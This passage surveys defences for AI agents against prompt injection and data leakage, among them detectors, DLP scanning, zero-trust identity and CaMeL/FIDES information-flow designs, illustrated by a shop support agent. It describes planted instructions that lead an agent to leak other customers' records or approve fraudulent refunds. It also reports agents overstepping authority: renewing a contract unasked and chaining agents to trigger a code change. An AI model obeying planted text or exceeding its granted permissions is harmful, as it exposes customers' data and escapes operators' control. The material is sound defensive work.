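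Classifiers can also learn shortcuts. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, found that some classifiers treated the word "ignore" as a sign of attack even when a programmer was asking about a warning message. They built a test of 339 harmless sentences containing such trigger words, and trained their own classifier, since renamed PIGuard, on 61,089 harmless samples and 15,666 injections. They then tested it on each token in its vocabulary separately. A single token cannot be an attack, so each one it flagged showed a bias. They had a language model write 1,000 harmless sentences using the flagged tokens, added these to the training data and retrained the classifier from scratch. Its accuracy on the trigger-word test rose from 64.3% to 87.3%, and it also caught a slightly larger share of attacks.

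Li and Liu then compared PIGuard with other detectors, including the first version of Prompt Guard and a hosted commercial service, Lakera Guard.

| Detector | Attacks caught | Ordinary text passed | Trigger-word text passed | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 97.1% | 26.8% | 0.9% | 15 ms |
| Protect AI | 48.6% | 86.2% | 56.6% | 16 ms |
| Lakera Guard | 53.2% | 90.9% | 87.6% | 710 ms |
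| GPT-4o as judge | 79.1% | 90.8% | 86.7% | 7,907 ms |
| PIGuard | 77.4% | 85.7% | 87.3% | 15 ms |

Protect AI's classifier caught nearly every attack in the company's own test but fewer than half in this one. Results depend heavily on which attacks are used, so operators need to test a detector on their own traffic before trusting a published figure.

Instead of running a detector, the operator can send text to a hosted service such as Google's Model Armor or Microsoft's Prompt Shields and get back a verdict. The vendor keeps the model and its training data private. Prompt Shields distinguishes attacks by the user from instructions hidden in documents, emails or tool responses. According to Microsoft, each check returns two true-or-false values, one for whether the service detected an attack and one for whether it filtered the text.

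An operator can also ask a general-purpose language model to judge whether a passage contains hidden instructions, which takes a prompt but no special training data. GPT-4o had the best average accuracy in Li and Liu's comparison, but it needed almost eight seconds per check. In *MELON*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested the same model as a judge on AgentDojo, protecting an agent that also ran on GPT-4o. The judge raised no false alarms on harmless tasks and cut the average attack success rate from 16.06% to 1.27%. However, the agent completed the user's task in only 20.83% of the attacked runs, down from 69.08%, because the judge ended a run whenever it found an injection, even if the agent would have ignored it.

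### A hidden key and a second run

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DataSentinel*, use a language model's weakness as the test. Their detector picks a random seven-character key and tells a separate model to repeat it while ignoring the text that follows, which is the text under suspicion. If the key is missing from the reply, the text has probably diverted the model. Write s for the instruction containing the key k, x for the text and g for the detecting model, with the plus sign again meaning "followed by". The rule is then:

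flag x if k does not appear in g(s + x).

A model that resists injection would make a poor detector here, so Liu and colleagues train theirs to be easier to hijack. They use ordinary language tasks as training data, with some serving as the injected tasks. Training alternates between two steps. First, an optimiser looks for injections that would hijack the application's model but still let the detecting model repeat the key. The researchers then adjust the detecting model so that it fails to repeat the key when given those injections but still repeats it when given clean text.

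Liu and colleagues report a false-alarm rate near zero and a miss rate of at most 7% across nine existing attacks. The same test with an untrained model missed up to 21%. Their experiments covered jobs such as summarising text and detecting spam, not agents with tools. The method also works less well when the attacker's task is the same kind as the user's. That could matter for the support agent, because an attacker may want it to do an ordinary order lookup for the wrong customer.

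Zhu and colleagues propose MELON, which checks whether the agent would make the same tool call without the user's request. A match is a sign of injection, because after a successful injection the next call depends mainly on the planted text and hardly at all on the request.

1. In the normal run, the model receives the user's request and the tool results so far, and proposes a tool call.

2. In a parallel run, the model receives the same tool results, but a neutral instruction replaces the request. It asks for a summary and tells the model to carry out any instructions in the text.

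3. MELON stores every tool call from the parallel run, because the injected task may surface there several steps earlier than in the normal run.

4. If a call in the normal run closely resembles a stored one, MELON stops the agent before the call executes. It measures resemblance by turning each call into a vector and comparing the angles between them, with a similarity threshold of 0.8.

MELON needs no training data. With GPT-4o, it reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 16.06% to 0.24%. It also roughly doubled the cost of model calls, and the share of tasks the agent completed when no attack was present fell from 80.41% to 68.04%. It raised false alarms on nine of 97 harmless tasks, all of which involved a user telling the agent to follow instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a web page. Zhu and colleagues consider these cases real security risks, although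 an operator whose agents routinely follow written procedures may disagree. They also studied 66 attacks that MELON missed across three models. Nearly three-quarters of these relied only on what the agent told the user, for example persuading them to buy something expensive, so there was no tool call to compare.

Zhu and colleagues also prove an error bound for a variant that averages the results of n different neutral instructions. If the expected similarity score lies a distance d on the correct side of the threshold, the chance of an error is at most exp(−2nd²). For 100 instructions and a distance of 0.2, the bound is about 0.03%. The proof assumes the results are independent, but a planted text that fools the model under one instruction may well fool it under others. A hundred extra runs per step would also take too much compute for most uses.

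### How DLP scanners recognise sensitive data

DLP looks for data that the operator already knows must not leave. Some of this data has a regular form that a scanner can recognize. A payment card number, for example, has a known length, and its last digit is a checksum calculated from the others with the Luhn formula. A random string of digits passes this check one time in ten, so the check removes about 90% of the false matches that random order numbers would cause. Many access keys are also easy to match because they begin with a fixed prefix.

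Pattern matching can find a card number, but exact matching can also identify whose it is, because it compares outgoing text with the operator's own records. The operator converts names, addresses and account numbers into keyed hashes, which are scrambled values that are always the same for the same input and key. The scanner hashes the words and phrases of an outgoing message and looks for these values, so it doesn't need a readable copy of the customer table. Many people share a surname, so a rule might require two fields from the same record, such as a surname and a postcode. In the online shop, the scanner can permit details of the customer who opened the ticket and block anyone else's.

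Document fingerprinting applies hashing to longer texts. The software hashes overlapping runs of words from a document, such as a confidential contract, and keeps some of the hashes. If enough of them match hashes computed from an outgoing message, the message probably includes a copied passage, even if the rest of it is new.

A classifier can flag sensitive documents that the operator has never seen or listed. Developers train it on examples of sensitive text, such as medical notes, source code or legal advice, along with unrelated text. It then scores new messages by how closely they resemble the sensitive examples, so it may also flag a harmless document on the same subject.

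Operators can also plant a marker, often called a canary, and raise an alert if it appears where it shouldn't. Anthropic's staff did this after the internal exercise in which an employee unwittingly had an agent send away cloud credentials. While they were discussing the malicious prompt on Slack, someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack, so they added a canary string to the thread to detect whether anything picked it up. The shop could plant a fictitious customer in its database. No real ticket would concern that customer, so almost any appearance of the name in outgoing traffic would be worth investigating. The canary would reveal a bulk export but not the theft of one real record.

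Most of these methods look for recognisable text, and an agent that encodes or rewords the data before sending it can defeat them.

### Reading encrypted traffic

Most web traffic uses TLS, the encryption behind "https" addresses. A proxy that does not decrypt this traffic can still record the destination's network address, the amount and timing of the traffic, and usually the host name that the client declares. It cannot read the page requested, any credentials or the contents in either direction. A normal request for the carrier's tracking page would therefore look almost the same as one with a customer's home address added to the end of the URL.

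To read encrypted traffic, a proxy has to become an endpoint of the connection, which engineers call terminating TLS. Copying the traffic as it passes isn't enough, because the client and server agree on keys that they never send over the network. The client also checks the server's certificate to detect impostors, so the proxy presents the agent with its own certificate for the carrier's host name, signed by a private authority that the operator has configured the sandbox to trust. The proxy decrypts the request, scans it and opens a second encrypted connection to the carrier. The reply returns the same way. Since the agent no longer sees the carrier's real certificate, the proxy has to verify it. Some programs accept only one particular certificate and refuse to connect through such a proxy, so the operator has to exempt them from inspection or do without them.

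Anthropic adopted this approach after files leaked through its own API, an approved destination, in requests that used an attacker's key. A proxy inside the agent's virtual machine now intercepts traffic to that API and passes only requests with the session token issued to that machine. The proxy runs there because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish the agent's requests from those of any other customer's software.

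Scanners in the harness or the tool gateway can often avoid the problem, since both handle tool calls and results as plain text. But traffic from a program the agent starts may bypass them, and then only a proxy that terminates TLS can read it. The support agent has no shell, so the shop needs such a proxy mainly for requests to the carriers' websites and the model provider.

### Scanners on the support agent's path

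Microsoft's Foundry platform lets operators scan an agent's traffic at four points: the user's input, each tool call, each tool response and the final output. Microsoft warns that an agent's own controls replace all those on its underlying model. If an operator configures scans only for the input and output, the tool calls and responses go unscanned.

The ticket is the support agent's user prompt. Anyone can write one, so tickets should go through a fast classifier, preferably one that doesn't mistake a customer's request to ignore an earlier message for an attack. Prompt Guard 2 can read only 512 tokens at a time, so Meta recommends splitting longer texts and scanning the parts in parallel.

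A detector is most important for the tool result, because the tracking page comes from outside the shop. Scanning the database record is also worthwhile, because a customer may have typed an instruction into the delivery notes months earlier. If the agent keeps memory between sessions, the harness should scan that memory when it loads. Anthropic's engineers expect such start-up checks to become more common and say the inspecting model can be small and fast.

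When an agent proposes a tool call, a scanner can compare it with the user's request, as MELON does, and exact matching can search the body of an email for other customers' details. Scanning tool calls can also catch harmful actions that no attacker caused. For example, Claude Code's auto mode, which automates some approvals, stops about 83% of what Anthropic calls overeager behaviours before they execute.

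The last place to inspect is the outbound request, where the sidecar terminates TLS and runs the DLP scan. A request to the carrier should contain a tracking number and little else, so a simple rule can reject anything longer. A request to the model provider is harder to check because it contains the whole message list, including customer details that the task needs. The harness resends the list at every step, so the scanner should record which parts it has already checked to avoid scanning the same ticket dozens of times.

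### Why most alerts are false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alerts when attacks are rare. Suppose a large operator's agents receive 100,000 tool results a day, of which 10 are poisoned. The detector catches 95% of the poisoned results and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, which is close to what Meta reports for Prompt Guard 2 on jailbreaks. Then:

- true alerts: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
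- false alerts: 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000
- share of alerts that are real: 9.5 ÷ (9.5 + 1,000) ≈ 0.9%

A reviewer would have to open more than a hundred alerts, on average, to find one attack. Catching every poisoned result would barely change this, because nearly all the alerts are false alarms. For half the alerts to be real, the detector could flag only about one harmless result in 10,000.

False alarms also add up within a task. If an agent reads 20 harmless results while handling a ticket, and each has an independent 1% chance of triggering a false alarm, a detector that stops the agent at every alert would interrupt about 18% of such tickets (1 − 0.99²⁰).

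These numbers are a reason not to send every alert to a person, but an alert can also trigger a slower, more careful check. A language model judging only the flagged results would read about 1,000 a day instead of 100,000. If it had the same error rates as the first detector and its mistakes were independent of the first detector's, about nine true alerts and ten false ones would remain, so nearly half would be real. Assuming independence is optimistic, because harmless text that looks suspicious to one detector is likely to look suspicious to another.

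Operators can also change what happens after an alert. For false alarms in Prompt Shields, Microsoft suggests recording detections without blocking the text, or exempting trusted sources. The first option isn't available for agents in Foundry, where Microsoft's controls, still in preview, can only block. The shop could write its own rule that lets the agent keep reading after an alert but holds its next email for review. That would avoid delaying tickets on which the agent sends nothing, but it wouldn't help with the poisoned results that the detector misses, about 15 a month in this example.

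## The case for verifying identity and permission on every request

The large operator's detector missed about 15 poisoned tool results a month. Advocates of zero trust plan for such misses by assuming that an attacker already controls the agent. They want every service the agent calls to check who is calling, on whose behalf, and whether that person is allowed to have what was requested. This would close the gap left by the online shop's restriction on its email tool, because a database that checked each query against the permissions of the person who opened the ticket would not release another customer's record.

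NIST's 2020 zero-trust publication predates agents built on language models, but its design still applies if each tool call is treated as a separate request to approve or deny. Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026) adapts the idea with cryptographic identities and permissions limited to each task.

### Official guidance and Anthropic's tiers

The most detailed official advice is the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends that each agent have its own cryptographic keys and that operators refuse any agent or key missing from a trusted registry. It also recommends that a central policy decision point check identity and permission at run time for each request, and that high-impact actions require credentials issued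 for that action.

One of its scenarios shows why a check at start-up is not enough. An organisation gives a ticket-handling agent broad access at launch, along with a third-party scheduling component that nobody has vetted properly. An attacker compromises the component. Because the agent relies on stored authorisation decisions, the attacker can use account-management functions that should require a new check each time, and then reach the agents that handle billing and refunds.

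The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A strict reading would rule out the shop's support agent because it handles customer records, no matter how well the shop verified the agent's requests. The guidance doesn't measure how much any of its recommendations reduce successful attacks.

NIST is at an earlier stage. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, propose a project to demonstrate existing identity standards on agents. They mostly ask questions, including how to set least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, reports more than 600 formal responses. The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence"),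 offers a summary of the comments and still lists the project as soliciting more.

Anthropic's framework sorts controls into three tiers, which its announcement calls Foundation, Advanced and Optimized. The names used here come instead from *Understanding Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Guide* (2026) by Pomerium, a company that sells access-control software.

| | Foundation | Enterprise | Advanced |
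|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Cryptographic identity and short-lived tokens | Managed certificates and mutual TLS | Keys held in hardware, with proof of what software is running |
| Permission | Fixed roles, with refusal by default | Rules that consider context, such as time and data sensitivity | A new decision at every action, and rights that expire with the task |
| Isolation | Services that accept only named callers | A separate sandbox for each agent | Confidential computing, which protects data in use with hardware |

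According to Pomerium, Anthropic's guide no longer accepts static API keys even at the lowest tier, because attackers with AI models find them quickly. The guide requires a new access decision for every action only at the top tier, which Pomerium describes as aspirational for most organisations. The six agencies recommend this check without dividing their advice into tiers, so an operator could meet Anthropic's middle tier and still fall short of what the agencies recommend.

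### An identity for each agent

An API key shows only that the caller has the key. The NIST blog post *Back to the Future* warns that such keys often lie unprotected in configuration files and logs. People also lend agents their own logins, which makes it hard to tell afterwards whether the person or the agent acted.

Workload identity replaces the shared key with a certificate for one running program. SPIFFE is a framework for issuing such identities, and SPIRE is software that implements it. In the shop's cluster, the process would go roughly like this:

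1. The operator registers a rule, for example that only pods running under a particular Kubernetes account can have the identity "support-agent".

2. When the agent's pod starts, SPIRE checks the pod's details with the machine and the cluster. The pod therefore needs no starting password that someone could steal.

3. SPIRE issues a certificate that expires soon, often within an hour, and renews it while the pod runs.

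4. When the agent connects to a tool server, each side presents a certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. This is mutual TLS. On an ordinary website, only the server does so.

Podala Narasimha would have the platform team control which rights go with the identity. Otherwise, an agent that can edit settings in its own part of the cluster might widen its own cloud permissions.

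Mutual TLS keeps out impostors, but it doesn't stop a genuine agent from following instructions on a hostile page, because the agent's certificate is still valid. The certificate is useful mainly because later permission rules depend on it. A rule about what the support agent may do has little value if any pod can claim to be the support agent.

### Tokens that carry the user's authority

The agent also needs proof of what it may do. This is usually a token issued under OAuth, a common standard for delegating access. The token's audience field names the service it is for, so a mail server should refuse a token meant for the database. A short lifetime limits how long a thief can use a stolen token. An extension called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession ties the token to a private key, so a stolen copy is useless without the key.

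OAuth token exchange adds the user's authority to the agent's. For the shop, it would work as follows:

1. A customer signs in and opens a ticket, and the shop's identity service issues a token for customer 1042.

2. When the agent wants to look up an order, the tool gateway sends that token and the agent's identity to the identity service.

3. The identity service returns a narrower token for the order database only. Its "sub" field names customer 1042 as the user, and its "act" field names the support agent as the party acting for her.

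4. The database checks both names and permits only what both parties may do.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) adds the task itself as a limit. A task token records the permitted purpose, and the agent's software exchanges it for credentials that cover one resource and action. If R(u) is the set of actions the user may take, R(a) the agent's set and S(t) the scope of the task, then

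permitted actions = R(u) ∩ R(a) ∩ S(t),

where ∩ means "in both sets". Customer 1042 may read her own orders and change her password. The agent may read any customer's orders but may not change passwords. Together they may only read her orders. If a hostile tracking page tells the agent to fetch customer 2210's orders, the database refuses, because customer 1042 has no right to them.

The exchanged token specifies whose authority a request relies on, which Hardy's compiler could not do. Token exchange is therefore this approach's most direct remedy for the confused deputy problem. It works only if the service checks both fields, because a database that checks only the agent's name would still release any customer's orders.

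The remedy also depends on the customer's login. An attacker can forge the sender of an email, so an emailed ticket is poor grounds for issuing a customer's token. The shop would have to make the customer sign in first or block the agent's access to account data.

Delegation can also make it unclear who is responsible for an agent's actions. In *Zero risk isn't the job*, Clinton (2026), Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, writes that everything the company deploys sits at one of two ends of a spectrum. At one end, an agent has its own narrow service account. At the other, an employee at the keyboard answers for what the agent does with the employee's credentials. He considers accountability ambiguous in between, where an agent uses someone's identity in systems that person isn't watching. The shop's agent falls in between, since customer 1042 can't see the database queries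 made in her name. Token exchange records both parties, but the shop still has to decide which member of staff answers for a mistake.

### Keeping credentials with a broker

OpenShell's supervisor and Tracekit Box's proxy are credential brokers, which keep secrets outside the sandbox and add them to approved requests. Anthropic's guide for operators describes two ways to build one. The agent can call a custom tool, and a service outside the sandbox makes the authenticated request. This avoids decrypting the agent's traffic, but each service the agent uses needs its own tool. Alternatively, a proxy that terminates TLS can add credentials to any web request, but this requires managing certificates.

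A broker can prevent theft of a credential but not its misuse. If its only rule is to authenticate requests to the mail server, it will also authenticate a request to send a harmful email, and so become a confused deputy itself. It also has limited control over tokens it has already issued. OpenAI warns that these stay valid until they expire or someone revokes them, and that ending a task may not cancel a token that another service holds. Revoking a credential also doesn't stop work already under way. An operator therefore needs one control to stop the agent and another to withdraw its access.

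### Judging the arguments of a tool call

Permission to use a tool is often too broad. In Podala Narasimha's example, an agent is allowed to change how many copies of a service run, but setting the number to zero would shut the service down. His gateway therefore sends a policy engine the agent's name, the user, the tool, the arguments and facts about the session. The engine is ordinary software that applies written rules, so hostile text cannot override them.

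His sample policy denies everything by default. It lets the agent read within its assigned parts of the cluster and propose changes to approved code repositories. The agent needs human approval to restart or resize a production service, and it may not scale one to zero.

The sample also shows how easily such rules become inconsistent. His table of autonomy levels lets agents restart services in a development environment without approval, but the sample policy has no rule permitting this, so it would block the restart. He offers the policy only as an illustration, and this mismatch is safe because it makes the policy stricter than the table. A policy that allowed more than the table does would create a security hole, which might go unnoticed because nobody complains when a request succeeds.

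### One decision in full

Suppose customer 1042 is an attacker. She plants an instruction on a parcel's tracking page, then signs in and opens ticket 7731 to report the parcel lost. The agent reads the page and asks to email customer 2210's order history to her. The shop's email tool, send_record, takes a record number and fetches the contents itself, so the policy engine can look up whose record it is.

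| Part of the decision | Value |
|---|---|
| Agent | support-agent, established by its certificate |
| Delegated user | customer 1042, from the exchanged token |
| Task | ticket 7731 |
| Tool | send_record |
| Arguments | record: order history of customer 2210; recipient: the address on the ticket |
| Session | the agent has read a page from outside the shop |
| Verdict | refuse |

The rule permits the call only if all of these conditions hold:

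- The caller is support-agent, and the ticket is open.
- The record belongs to the customer named in the token.
- The recipient is the verified address on that customer's account.

If the session includes text from outside the shop, the rule also holds the email for a staff member to review. This follows Clinton's suggested default, under which an email agent that reads web search results may draft messages but not send them outside the company without review.

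Here the caller, the ticket and the recipient all pass. The record fails, because it belongs to customer 2210 and the token names customer 1042. The gateway refuses the call and writes a log entry:

```
time=10:42:07 trace=c81f agent=support-agent user=customer-1042
task=ticket-7731 tool=send_record record=customer-2210
recipient=ticket-address outside_text=yes
rule=record-owner-must-match verdict=refuse approval=none effect=none
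```

These fields broadly follow OpenAI's minimum list, which covers who started the work, which agent acted, what it tried to do, what the policy decided and what changed as a result. The entry leaves out the order history because a log full of customer records would give attackers more data to steal. The trace number links the entry to the ticket and the tracking page, so an investigator can find the planted instruction.

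If an honest customer had asked for her own record, all three conditions would have held and the email would have waited for a member of staff to approve it. In Podala Narasimha's design, the approval expires and applies to a hash of the tool's name and arguments. If the agent changed the recipient after approval, the hash would no longer match and the gateway would refuse the call.

The policy engine can apply this rule because the record number is a structured argument. If the agent could type the order history into the body of an ordinary email, the engine would have only free text to work with, and the shop would again have to scan for leaks. The check at the database would then matter more, because the agent can't type out a record it never received.

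### A final check at the service

A gateway protects only the traffic that passes through it. OpenAI advises operators to put each control as close as possible to the effect it limits. For example, the payment system should enforce the payment threshold. Pomerium attributes a similar principle to Anthropic's guide, in which each service accepts connections only from named callers, with network barriers as a backstop.

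In Kubernetes, for example, every change to a cluster goes through the API server, which identifies the caller and then checks whether the caller's role permits that kind of change. A role that permits scaling a service to two copies also permits scaling it to zero. An admission policy can allow the first change and reject the second, because it checks the content of a change before the API server accepts it.

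Podala Narasimha's sample admission policy stops agents from deleting services, scaling them to zero, or changing the parts of the cluster that run Kubernetes and the agents. If the API server cannot evaluate the policy, it refuses the request. Even if an attacker steals an agent's token and bypasses the gateway through a mistake in the default-deny network rules, a request to shut down the checkout service still arrives under the agent's name, so the cluster can reject it.

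The sample, however, applies only to accounts in the agents' own part of the cluster. In his architecture, a tool server with a different account sends normal changes to the API server, so the rule as written would ignore them. It would also miss requests made through Kubernetes' impersonation feature, which he suggests for delegated work, because these arrive under the human user's name. His description of the full architecture does extend the policies to the tool servers. An operator who copied only the sample would be covered if an agent bypassed the gateway, but not if the gateway let through a bad call.

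The gateway remains useful because the API server has no information about the ticket or alert behind a request, or about whether the agent had just read an untrusted web page. The shop's mail server could likewise accept requests only from the email tool and limit the number of messages, while the gateway checks whether a particular record should go to a particular customer.

### When the agent misuses a valid permission

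Anthropic concedes the main objection in its own announcement, writing that traditional access controls "won't prevent agents from misusing legitimate permissions". OpenAI gives the example of an invoice-processing agent that notices the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The vendor and amount may be within policy, but nobody authorised the agent to commit the company to a new contract.

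A case at Anthropic shows how agents' permissions can combine. Clinton describes an agent that helped with security incidents. It could read production logs, post on Slack and draft documents, but not change code. In November 2025 the company moved it from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5 and left its tools, permissions and prompts unchanged. During an incident, the agent found the cause before any human had arrived. It then used Slack to ask another agent, which had access to the code, to write a fix. A person reviewed the fix before it went into production.

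Clinton takes this as evidence that the controls work, since the only step resembling a change to production still needed human review. That is fair, but the review was part of the second agent's workflow, and nobody looking at the first agent's permissions would have predicted that it could trigger a code change. Checks on each request would have passed every step, because each agent did only what its own account allowed. To catch this, the second agent's tools would need a record that the request began with an agent that had no right to change code, which an ordinary Slack message doesn't carry. NIST points to a proposed standard, Transaction Tokens, that would pass such context along a chain of people and agents so that authority shrinks at each step. It would help only where agents communicate through channels that use it.

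Defenders of the zero-trust view reply that permissions should be narrow enough to leave little to misuse. Resilient Cyber, a practitioner's newsletter, explains that the principle of "least agency" in Anthropic's guide limits what an agent can decide as well as what it can reach. An agent that needs one kind of database lookup should get a form with blanks to fill in, not the ability to write any query. Clinton would remove individual actions from a connected service, so that an agent can read and search but has no delete command to call. These limits work whatever the agent has read, but they make it less flexible, and NIST's question of how to choose them when the work is unpredictable remains unanswered.

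Limits on rate and volume reduce harm that comes from repetition. If the shop has 200,000 customers and its agent handles 400 tickets a day, a cap of 500 records a day would stretch the theft of the whole customer table over 400 days. The cap would not stop the first customer's record from leaking. Accounts of Anthropic's guide differ on how effective these limits are. Resilient Cyber lists them among the hard boundaries that an agent cannot override, while a summary by the blogger pratikdhanave puts them among measures that create friction, which a patient attacker can outlast. Both can be right, because a cap reliably stops a runaway loop but only slows a thief. The blogger advises removing a capability rather than throttling it.

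Steps that can't be undone call for human approval. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners want the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which steps need it. Their examples include resetting systems, sending data out of the network and deleting important records. OpenAI suggests identifying the most consequential action an agent can complete before someone else has to decide. It also notes that approving an email at the end doesn't undo the agent's earlier reading of sensitive data, which could leave by another permitted path. Approval fatigue is a reason to keep such checks for rare steps.

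A hostile tracking page can still get a fraudulent refund past these checks. Suppose an attacker has received a parcel and controls a page that reports it lost. The support agent relies on the page and proposes a refund to the customer who opened the ticket, for the right order and the right amount. The certificate, token and arguments are all valid, and a staff member who checks the proposal against the same page will probably approve it.

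## The case for limiting what untrusted text can influence

The refund fraud succeeds because text on a stranger's web page determines what the agent does next. Scanning and containers do not remove this fault, because the model still receives instructions and data through one channel. Some designers would fix it by building the agent so that untrusted text can supply facts but cannot determine which actions the agent takes.

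Supporters of these limits also distrust success rates that sound high. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025), who coined the term "prompt injection", notes that vendors advertise products as catching 95% of attacks, which he calls a failing grade in web security. He advises people who connect tools to an agent to avoid certain combinations altogether.

### Three properties that are dangerous together

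Willison's "lethal trifecta" is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read a planted instruction, fetch the data and send it to the attacker. If any one is missing, the theft fails. The third is easy to overlook because even loading an image or showing the user a link can carry data out. Users can also accidentally give an agent all three by connecting tools from several suppliers. One GitHub connector had all three by itself: it could read public bug reports that anyone could file, read private code and publish changes.

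Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the warning into a design rule. Until software can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it changes state or communicates externally.

The third property is wider than Willison's, so the rule also covers an agent that deletes records or makes payments. If a task needs all three properties in one context window, a person or another reliable check has to approve the agent's actions.

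The support agent has all three properties, since it reads tickets and tracking pages (A), queries the customer database (B), and sends email (C). Removing A would mean ignoring customers, and removing B would leave an agent that can only answer general questions. The shop therefore has to restrict C by having the agent draft emails and refunds for staff to approve. Meta would also let an agent write to trusted recipients without approval, but the shop can't assume that the person who opened a ticket is trusted, because they may be the attacker. Web requests need a limit too. The travel assistant in Meta's example may not visit URLs it has composed itself, and the shop could likewise have its tracking tool build the URL from the parcel number on the order.

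Podala Narasimha matches each property to a control that Kubernetes operators already have. Tool permissions determine what the agent reads, cluster roles and the placement of secrets determine what it can access, and egress policy determines where it can send data.

The shop might try to satisfy the rule by having one session read the ticket and another query the database. That fails if the first session passes free text to the second, because the text can include an instruction planted in the ticket. The first session has to pass on something too constrained to contain an instruction.

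### CaMeL: planning before reading

In 2025 Debenedetti and colleagues presented CaMeL (short for "CApabilities for MachinE Learning"), a Google DeepMind system that applies this idea inside a single task. It builds on Willison's "dual LLM" pattern, in which a privileged model plans and a quarantined model reads. Suppose the shop's standing request is to check the carrier's page for each lost-parcel ticket, email the customer the result, and propose a refund if the parcel is lost. CaMeL would work roughly like this:

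1. The privileged model sees the request and the tool descriptions, but neither the ticket's text nor the tracking page. It writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.

```
order  = get_order(ticket=7731)
page   = fetch_tracking(order.parcel)
status = ask_reader(page, options=["in transit", "delivered", "lost"])
send_email(to=order.email, template="parcel status", value=status)
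if status == "lost": propose_refund(order)
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. It stores their results in variables that the privileged model never sees.

3. Where the plan needs a fact from free text, the interpreter asks the quarantined model, which has no tools. Here it must pick one of three words.

4. The interpreter tags every value with its source and with who may read it. A value computed from others inherits their tags, so "status" counts as coming from the carrier's page.

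5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tags on the arguments. It might allow an email only if the address comes from the shop's own records.

An injection on the tracking page can reach only the quarantined model. From there, according to *CaMeLoT* (2026), it can only alter a variable's value. It cannot add a step that fetches customer 2210's orders, because the program is already written.

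The tags repair a flaw in the dual LLM pattern. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, recounts the example of a user who asks an agent to find Bob's address in some meeting notes and send him a document. An attacker who can edit the notes can change the address, so the agent follows its original plan but sends the document to the attacker. CaMeL's tags would mark the address as coming from an untrusted source, and its policy could require the user's approval before the agent sends the document.

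### FIDES: labels on the conversation

Microsoft's FIDES keeps the ordinary agent loop, in which the model chooses its next call after each result. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, attach two labels to every piece of data. The integrity label is "trusted" or "untrusted", and anything derived from untrusted data is untrusted. The confidentiality label lists the permitted readers, and data derived from two sources may go only to people who can read both. If an email draws on the orders of customers 1042 and 2210, its permitted readers are

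{1042, staff} ∩ {2210, staff} = {staff},

so the agent may not send it to either customer.

The system uses these labels to allow consequential calls, such as payments, only in a trusted context, and to let data go only to its permitted readers. A simple version gives the whole conversation one label, which becomes untrusted as soon as the agent reads a web page. FIDES avoids this by storing any result that would worsen the label in a variable and showing the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading its contents, or ask a separate model, which has no tools, to extract information from it.

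Sometimes the agent has to know what untrusted text contains before it can choose its next step. FIDES can then restrict answers about the text to a narrow format. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, and a choice among three parcel statuses carries at most about 1.6 bits, which is too little to convey an instruction. The operator can decide to let such answers influence actions despite their untrusted source.

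### How many tasks survive

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Without policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With checks, none succeeded against either. The price was in completed tasks, measured here without attacks:

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | One label for the conversation, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
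|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

Hiding text in variables recovered some of the task completion lost to the checks, but FIDES still completed far fewer tasks than the unprotected agent. Some of the gap came from GPT-4o's trouble with variables. Switching to OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, raised FIDES's travel score from 41% to 68%.

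The zero result also depends on how the researchers labelled the fields. They marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it, so the labels covered every route those attacks could take. An operator has to guess the routes, and an attacker could exploit any field wrongly marked as trusted.

CaMeL has a similar trade-off. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found it the most effective of ten defences overall, but it also reduced task completion the most on four of five models. If CaMeL's policies are correct, rewording an attack doesn't help, because they check where a value came from, not how the text is phrased.

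Stronger models lose less from planning without seeing untrusted text. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks in which a coordinating agent delegates to four others. CaMeL lowered task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Security policies were switched off, so these losses come from the planning method alone. Enabling policies can cause large further losses. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that it halves the number of tasks CaMeL completes in AgentDojo's banking setting.

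The policy's strictness matters as much as the architecture. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compared FIDES's rules with a policy that checks the origin of each argument and still permits some actions after the agent has read untrusted text. Both kept attack success below 1%, but the agent completed 33.2% of tasks under FIDES's rules and 62.5% under the other policy.

### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

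Some of the lost usefulness is inherent in planning ahead. A plan made in advance cannot handle "do everything on my to-do list" if the list is on a web page, because the actions depend on the page's contents. Costa and colleagues classed 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks and 10% of its travel tasks as dependent on data in this way, but more than 40% of its banking and Slack tasks. Many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it.

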